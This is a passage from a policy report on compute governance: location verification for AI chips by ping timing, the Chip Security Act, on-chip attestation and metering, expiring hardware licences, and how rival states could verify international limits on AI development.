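Nobody knows the total. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 450,000 chips in one place could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 64 days.

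These estimates are very uncertain because they extrapolate from detected smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together give only a minimum. If those schemes involved 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggled chips undetected, and 500,000 with nine-tenths undetected.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification limits where a chip can be by timing a signed message between it and servers at known places. A single check has four steps:

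1. A server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the round trip took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The conversion is

d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The time is halved because the signal travels both ways. Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Nothing travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the chip is within

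300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km.

Light is slower in glass, and IETF (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, gives its speed in a typical fibre-optic cable as 200,000 kilometres per second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. But a smuggler might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre, so 1,500 km is the safer limit.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in any of China's large cities, since the nearest, Sanya on Hainan island, is almost 2,000 km away. The reply time can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, but ruling out those Chinese cities is often enough for export controls. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove only that the chip is not in China.

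A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the message's travel time can't be removed. Cables don't run in straight lines and routers take time to pass messages on, so a 10-millisecond reply usually comes from much nearer than 1,000 km. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, needs at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. Passing the message through a computer in Singapore doesn't help the smuggler, because the random number still has to reach the chip for signing. According to AI Frontiers, tampering with the timing produces an unusually broad range of possible locations, which would be a reason to investigate.

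*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that timing-based location checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, which is their main advantage over satellite positioning.

### What the physics does not guarantee

Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip's response time limits how far away its signing key can be. This limits the chip's own location only if the key has stayed inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer location checks promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

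Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The results are promising, but they don't show that the method can distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips or resist attempts to imitate a chip.

The servers also have to be trustworthy, because an attacker who controlled one could report a shorter time than the server measured, or secretly move it. And the authority needs a record of which key belongs to which buyer, or it won't notice when a chip never responds.

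A chip can respond to a timing check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where diversion can also happen. If chips that should have been running for months don't respond, that is a useful lead, but an investigator still has to find out whether they are in China or in a delayed data centre.

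### CSET's comparison of the methods

In October 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification

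The evaluation required each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than location checks in any scenario. This makes sense, since one more ping costs almost nothing. The result is strong evidence about relative cost, but the cheaper method could still miss most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much location checks would deter smuggling.

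Brass and Aarne estimated in their earlier report for IAPS that a software-only timing system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A smuggled chip is worth about $36,000 to $50,000 by the 2024 estimate above, so the system would cost at most about as much as 20 to 28 chips. Investigating its alarms would cost far more. CSET's comparison is more useful for choosing between methods, because it relates each method's cost to the number of chips it finds.

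CSET estimates that ping-based verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. This matters less for rules about which country a chip is in, except near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

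CSET therefore recommends physical inspections as a supplement. A ping can direct inspectors to a suspicious site, where they can count the chips and read their serial numbers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced chips exported from the US. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the checks would also help American exporters, because without them officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and more exports, which allow more diversion.

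The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the department's options as facility inspections, statements by companies and ping-based signals.

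With this menu of options, Commerce could replace ping-based verification with inspections, without a new law, if smugglers learned to defeat the pings. But the department could also choose to rely on a company's own statements, which are the weakest evidence when the company is helping the smugglers.

Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections and doesn't require surprise visits. This is a weakness, because an owner who knows an inspection is coming could borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirement. Under the March version, the department has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, and it may decide not to require them at all.

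Companies would have to report chips whose location they can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs. Repeated checks make these reports much more useful because they help separate smuggled chips from faulty ones. Suppose a million chips abroad have the feature, smugglers have taken 20,000 of them to China, and 1% of the rest fail a monthly check because of ordinary faults. The first month produces 29,800 alarms, of which 9,800 are false. If the faults are independent from month to month, only about 98 legitimate chips fail both of the first two checks, while the smuggled ones keep failing. In practice, more legitimate chips would fail twice, because some will stay in storage for months.

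The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott, the Senate Banking chair, had signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, however, the final text had not appeared. Faisal describes the Act's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET found that inventory tools are not secure enough.

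### Is it "potentially infeasible"?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that an industry letter asked for a feasibility review first, and that Nvidia was concerned tracking could damage customers' trust.

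But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Nvidia's own product is better evidence than Foster's account, which comes from one side of the dispute. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The product, Fleet Intelligence, uses data from servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia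 announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", specialist companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool. It said the tool already covered over 100,000 data-centre chips.

So location checks are feasible for cooperative customers but better described as untested against smugglers, who have strong reasons to interfere with the software or extract a key. The deployment also covers only 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's AI chips if there are roughly 20 million. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or which chips it covers.

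### A chip in the right place can serve the wrong customer

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is infeasible at scale and that location means little without context. Fleet Intelligence weakens the first claim, but the second is right. A chip in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and it would pass a location check either way.

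The US now regulates such remote use separately. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires overseas data centres to have a licence if they supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An H100 has about 16,000 points by the usual export-control measure, so the limit is around 750 of those chips.

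Enforcing that limit depends on the identity checks and billing records described earlier, and a ping can't help with it. Faisal reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips to them. If location checks make smuggling harder, more Chinese companies will probably try to rent chips through intermediaries, and these records will matter more.

In the ratings below, the hostile party is a smuggler or a state that has physical possession of the chips.

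| Assumption | How much depends on it | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing can show that a chip is outside a forbidden country | Replaceable under the Chip Security Act, necessary for region locking | Currently deployable on supported chips | Near-term against ordinary smugglers, requires R&D against a state |
| The signing key stays inside the chip | Necessary for ping-based verification | Currently deployable | Requires R&D |
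| Hardware fingerprints can replace keys | Helpful | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
| Inspectors can confirm that chips are where they should be | Replaceable by timing for routine checks | Currently deployable | Currently deployable with surprise visits, if the host country allows them |
| Location shows who is using a chip | Necessary if a remote-access rule relies on location | False | False |

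Region locking needs much more reliable checks than the Chip Security Act does, because a false alarm shuts down a lawful customer's chip, whereas under the Act it leads to a report and perhaps a visit. In the example with a million chips, 9,800 lawful customers' chips would stop working in the first month unless the system allowed time for repairs.

Neither policy would do much about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install tracking software. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the H200 and earlier chips outside China, authorities would need inspections or another method.

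## Can a chip prove what it has computed?

The signed statements behind Nvidia's location tool, known as attestation, can also cover the software that a chip runs. They could therefore help a regulator learn what the chip has been doing, which a location check cannot show. Proposals for on-chip verification would let a developer prove how much computing went into a model, which software and data it used, and whether the work followed an agreed rule. This evidence would be most useful when a company runs its own data centres, because no cloud provider keeps independent records. But that company also has physical possession of the hardware that produces the evidence.

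### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation usually depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's own operator. Ansari describes how it works on Nvidia's H100:

1. **Fused key.** During manufacture, the maker permanently writes secret keys into the chip.
2. **Secure boot.** When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries the maker's signature.
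3. **Signed report.** The chip issues a report on its identity and firmware, with a signature that traces back to the fused keys.
4. **Check.** Protected software on an ordinary processor in the same machine verifies the report before it sends the chip any sensitive code or data.

This identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the model trained on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab extends this to software and data. The hardware keys sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor can compare these signatures with the developer's logs. The record is hard to falsify, but it covers only the work that the developer chose to run this way. The developer could train another model on the same chips with the protection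 switched off.

Older papers mention another limit that no longer holds. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that the protection did not yet cover work spread over several AI chips, and Ansari repeated this a year later. But Nvidia's release notes for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, already describe a mode that places eight linked chips in one protected virtual machine. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors together, at up to 98% of unprotected speed. Nvidia lists that system as in full production.

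A frontier run needs many racks. For a run on 72,000 chips, for example, a regulator would have to combine evidence from 1,000 racks. At a conference in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, presented a way to extend the protection across several machines. They also listed remaining problems, including inconsistent standards and the difficulty of linking separate components so that nobody can swap one out or have another device respond in its place.

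The larger problem is that Nvidia sells this protection to customers who don't trust their cloud provider, but a regulator may not trust the customer or the chip's owner. Ansari quotes a RAND report warning that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari therefore rates commercial attestation as near-term, but says attestation strong enough for a treaty requires R&D.

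### Counting operations on the chip

A compute meter would count the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator wouldn't have to rely on the developer's own count. Ansari compares three designs.

| Design | How it counts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | The H100 already records operations, memory use, data traffic and power | Cheapest, since the circuits exist | Engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can reach them |
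| Distributed security blocks | Thousands of tiny circuits each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works | A cheat has to defeat most of the blocks | No sealed boundary protects them |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a sealed enclosure monitors what enters and leaves the AI chip | One boundary is easier to protect | It is a single point of failure, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |

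Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and developing enclosed processors for international agreements. This seems sensible, although the enclosed design is far from ready. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured either of the two new designs or tested one against physical attack. Ansari rates metering as requiring R&D.

Finding the total computing used for a model requires combining the counts from individual chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips attach a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result, stating how much computing went into it. If three groups of chips contribute 4, 5 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined receipt shows 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could then prove, for example, that the total is below 2 × 10^25 FLOP without revealing the exact figure. The system has to trace where each contribution came from,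 or it will count some of the work twice when results split and merge.

Receipts could also help show that a company did not carry out a secret run. If they account for everything its chips could have computed in a month, the chips had no capacity left for one. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each. Their capacity over 30 days is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the receipts cover 95% of it, the missing 5% is at most 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the European threshold. But eight months of such gaps could add up to enough computation to reach the threshold, so an inspector would have to track the total over time.

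Even a perfect meter would leave some of the loopholes in compute thresholds open. A developer could generate text with an undeclared model and feed it in as ordinary training data, and the compute used to generate it would not appear on a receipt. A developer could also train several smaller models separately and combine them. Petrie and colleagues think disguised data is probably a solvable problem, and that regulators can partly compensate for combined models by setting lower limits.

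Measuring a chip's computation cannot show whether the work was harmful. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) points out that attestation can confirm that a particular model used a particular amount of compute, but not how the result affected anyone. If a model searches a program for security flaws, for example, the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

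### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor, part of a larger proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It encrypts and signs what leaves the chip, and checks the chip's work against the rules the parties have agreed. Because it can run new software, a regulator could change a compute limit or add a required safety test without replacing the hardware. The processor needn't be very powerful. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to spot-check an Nvidia Blackwell chip by repeating the work of one of its 192 computing units, which takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

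A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If its sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign valid receipts. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

Companies have made enclosures like this for decades, but mainly for small security processors. In April 2025, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under the US standard for such devices. Engineers would have to adapt the enclosures to AI chips, which give off far more heat and need fast connections to thousands of other chips.

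One quicker option is to replace the network card in an existing server with one that acts as the guarantee processor, which could work because data passing between machines already goes through that card. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems. A retrofitted card is easier to detach from the AI chip than a built-in processor, so it would still need a good enclosure.

### Replaying parts of a training run

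Proof-of-learning needs less new hardware. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and records the order in which the model received its data. A verifier loads one snapshot, repeats the recorded steps, and checks whether the result is close to the next snapshot. The two won't match exactly, because small random differences in the hardware affect the calculation.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced the method, explains that a verifier can check one segment of training without repeating everything before it, because each training step depends only on the model's current state and the training settings.

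Random checks can easily miss a small number of faked segments. If a developer fakes 10 of the 1,000 segments in a training run, replaying 50 at random has about a 40% chance of including a fake. Raising that chance to 95% requires replaying about a quarter of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) therefore proposes retraining the segments that look suspicious, such as those with unusual changes in the weights or in the model's error rate.

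A valid record of one training run doesn't show that the developer did no others. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that firmware on every large AI chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would retrieve snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer for the training record behind each one. A snapshot that matches no declared run would be evidence of a secret one. The scheme also requires authorities to monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked ones.

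To replay a run, the verifier needs the developer's weights and data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Ansari rates the method as requiring R&D because the existing schemes rely on rules of thumb that nobody has proved secure.

### Why not a mathematical proof?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the weights or data, and the verifier doesn't have to trust any chipmaker. Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is extremely slow.

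*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a 90-day training run would take the same chips about 246 years.

These proofs take so much computation for two main reasons. AI chips are fast because they use low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often very large ones. A proof must also account for every intermediate value, and these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model.

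*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proving the full training process "prohibitively expensive" and offers a way to prove the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model had been trained. This could help an auditor confirm a capability test result without seeing the weights, but it can't show how much compute the developer used, so it doesn't help enforce a compute limit.

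### Licences that expire

The methods so far produce evidence. A hardware licence would go further and stop a chip from working without permission. An authority can't rely on sending a "stop" signal, because the owner could disconnect the chip. The proposals therefore make the chip stop by default unless it keeps receiving authorisation. In the design that Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes, each security block on the chip goes through these steps:

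1. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

With 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, the system would take up around 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

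*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a simpler version that would use firmware on existing types of chip and measure the allowance in clock cycles. An expired licence doesn't have to stop the chip completely. Ansari describes a RAND scheme that would reduce the chip's performance to 1% of its normal level, and Gomes also prefers restrictions to immediate shutdown.

At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 10,000 stolen chips with a full 30 days left on their licences could still complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Seven-day licences would cut the possible computation to about a quarter of that, but would give lawful owners less time to fix a broken connection to the authority.

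The signing key is an attractive target because anyone who steals it can authorise any number of chips. If someone destroyed every copy, all the licensed chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping secure backups and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key.

### How strong does the protection have to be?

Of Ansari's three tiers of adversary, a commercial firm would mostly look for flaws in the hardware's software, and signed firmware already makes that harder. A well-funded group outside government could also attack selected chips physically. A state could do this with better laboratories, but it would have to alter chips one by one, which is impractical for the tens of thousands in a large training run. Ansari therefore thinks the more serious threat from states is a weakness planted during design or manufacture, because it would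 affect every chip in a production run.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes taking apart and testing a random sample of finished devices. Inspectors who sample one device in 1,000 have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device if 1,000 are compromised, and a 95% chance if 3,000 are. This is a good defence against a secret training run, as long as the inspectors can recognise the weakness, but a poor one against model theft, for which one compromised device may be enough.

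Ansari asks only that tampering by states leave evidence. This works well for claims about the past, since a state that opened thousands of enclosures would have to hide the damage from every later inspection. It works less well for promises about the future, because a state that has decided to break an agreement openly won't care about broken seals. Petrie and Aarne therefore say those promises need an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can get around its rules, which is much harder to build.

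### Five to eight years

Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, followed by about 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If development began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years, assuming that new chips keep making older ones obsolete at the recent rate. They had hoped to have systems ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade.

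The delay matters because governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036. Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering, because adoption depends mainly on Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Petrie and colleagues expect AI to speed up the work on verification software. AI will probably do less to speed up the replacement of chips already in data centres, which takes years.

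### Sovereignty, privacy and abuse

Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could control the licences together, to meet the sovereignty objection to foreign-controlled off-switches. This helps, but the voting rule creates a new problem. If every government must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips, and if one signature is enough, any government can exempt its friends. A majority rule avoids both problems but lets a bloc of countries act against the rest. Ansari rates shared control as speculative, since no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. The better reply to the sovereignty objection is to use the hardware only to produce evidence, with no power to switch chips off.

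Supporters can point out that combined receipts reveal much less than an inspector would learn from a company's logs. The original idea for FlexHEG offered more privacy, with chips that would enforce the rules without telling any authority who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is probably infeasible, at least at first, because early devices would need occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

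Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have significant potential for **abuse**. They propose requiring several major states to approve every rule, and having chips always allow some basic uses, such as work on small clusters, without a licence. They add that determined states can already conduct comprehensive surveillance. That last reply is weak, because a tool that makes surveillance cheaper will probably lead to more of it. Critics also have a strong technical argument, because early devices probably couldn't prevent a future software update from making them report on users. The protection would therefore depend on whoever approves the updates.

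In the ratings below, the hostile party is an owner with physical possession of the chips. The ratings against such an owner match Ansari's, which don't cover zero-knowledge proofs separately. For a cooperative party, four ratings are higher than Ansari's, because Nvidia now offers attestation for a whole rack, the H100 already has counters, proof-of-learning has no secrecy problem if the developer shares its data, and a firmware licence could use security features that chips already have.

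| Technique | How much depends on it | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of hardware and software | Necessary for any on-chip evidence | Currently deployable within a rack, near-term for a frontier run | Requires R&D |
| Compute metering | Helpful for a reporting law, necessary for a limit that chips enforce | Near-term with existing counters | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Replaceable where inspectors can see the developer's records | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
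| Proof-of-learning | Replaceable by trustworthy metering for compute limits | Near-term if the developer shares its data | Requires R&D |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a full frontier run | Replaceable by attestation or replay | Speculative | Speculative |
| Expiring hardware licences | Necessary for remote shutdown | Near-term in firmware | Requires R&D |
| Shared control of licences | Necessary if no single state may hold the switch | Speculative | Speculative |

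Reporting laws don't depend on any of these techniques, but a law requiring chips to refuse unlicensed training runs would. For years, that law would also miss every older chip still in use.

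## Could rival states verify a limit on AI development?

An international limit on AI would have to cover chips already in use, and neither of two rival governments could order the other's companies to open their records. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement whose signatories want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. They write that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

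The signatories want the option to slow down because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from holding back but each fears being the only one to do so.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also warned in September that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight,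 according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). These measures fall short of a limit on development, but each country would still need a reason to believe the others' test results.

### What the parties would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A state has to show that the computations it declares follow the agreed rules, and that it isn't running any large undeclared ones, meaning those that use thousands of AI chips for months.

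| Question | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Confirm a model's code, training data and compute |
| Does the work meet the rules? | Confirm the results of a test for help with weapons |
| Did known data centres do anything else? | Account for all the computing at a declared site |
| Does anyone have a hidden data centre? | Search for undeclared sites and untracked chips |

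*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, examines three example goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are genuine. Scher and Thiergart chose these goals to illustrate the range of verification methods and don't claim that the goals would make the best treaty.

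For the second goal, one promising method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Suppose 128 chips have fast connections to one another but share a link to the outside that carries only one megabyte per second. That is enough for about 250,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, so the group can still serve users. But a full set of updates to a 400-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 800 gigabytes. Sending it once would take more than nine days, so the group could hardly take part in a distributed training run. It could still generate synthetic training data for someone else, because that only involves sending text.

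The third goal depends on evaluation science as well as security. A protected environment can show that testers examined the same model the developer later deployed, but it can't make a weak test informative.

### How soon could this work?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It finds that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields, such as AI-enabled weapons, face both technical and political barriers. It also concludes that research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security.

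| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. The first assumption is more pessimistic than Epoch AI's estimates for distributed training. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under milder ones. But the forecast also relies on an optimistic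 political assumption, that governments will pay for the equipment and let others install it.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, gives a more hopeful view of the near future. It lists the amount of compute, its location, and its division between training and inference as things outsiders can verify now or soon. The difference is probably partly because the brief includes audits by people, which require some access and trust. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, ask what would work when a state is looking for ways to cheat.

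### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that using several together would compensate for failures in individual layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Gives the most detailed view | States may distrust the supplier or have to replace old chips |
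| Network taps | Devices copy data moving between chips, and analysts compare it with declared work | Engineers can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Outside sensors | Power meters, for example, estimate total work, which the declarations have to match | Engineers can add them to existing chips | Analysis needs a separate cluster that both sides trust |
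| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Needs little new technology | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Has precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | May not need the other state's consent | Outsiders find the evidence hard to check |

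The layers are less independent than they look. A small team of loyal people could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. It makes more sense to combine these checks with hardware, since a loyal employee can't make a power meter give a false reading without tampering with it. However, Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

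### Network taps and recomputation

The most detailed design for the hardware layers is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and wants an international agreement to prevent it.

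Cankaya assumes that neither state trusts any processor the other has made. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's design therefore has each side use its own computers and connects them with optical parts that both can inspect.

1. **Seal a group of servers.** The state under inspection puts perhaps a few hundred chips in a unit that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
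2. **Tap the cables.** A glass splitter copies the traffic to a tap, which turns it into hashes, the same kind of short code that signed metadata uses. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state. The inspected state recalculates them to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. **Declare the work.** The inspected state keeps the original data and lists what each stretch of traffic was, such as an answer to a user's question.
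4. **Choose a sample.** The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random. The inspected state can't substitute more innocent data, because the new data would produce different hashes.
5. **Recompute.** The inspected state feeds the chosen data into a sealed auditing room on its own site. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each confirms that the data matches the hashes, repeats the declared computation, and checks whether it followed the rules.
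6. **Release the result.** Nothing leaves the room unless the computers agree. If all is well, the result might contain only the hashes they checked.

If the original data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the inspected state fails the check. If the data matches but the recomputation produces a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate.

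Recomputation also needs fast chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the inputs but not the answer that the inspected state claims, so a compromised chip can't copy that answer. A much simpler trusted device then compares the chip's answer with the claimed one.

The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve users as a self-contained unit, but the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. Inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster or tap its much faster internal connections. For a treaty that limits training, this is a serious gap at sites that still do permitted training runs. At other sites, sealing the units already slows large training runs considerably. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 300 isolated chips would need about 2.6 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

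Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to be deployable in weeks or months. Nobody has built the whole system, but some parts exist.

| Part | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
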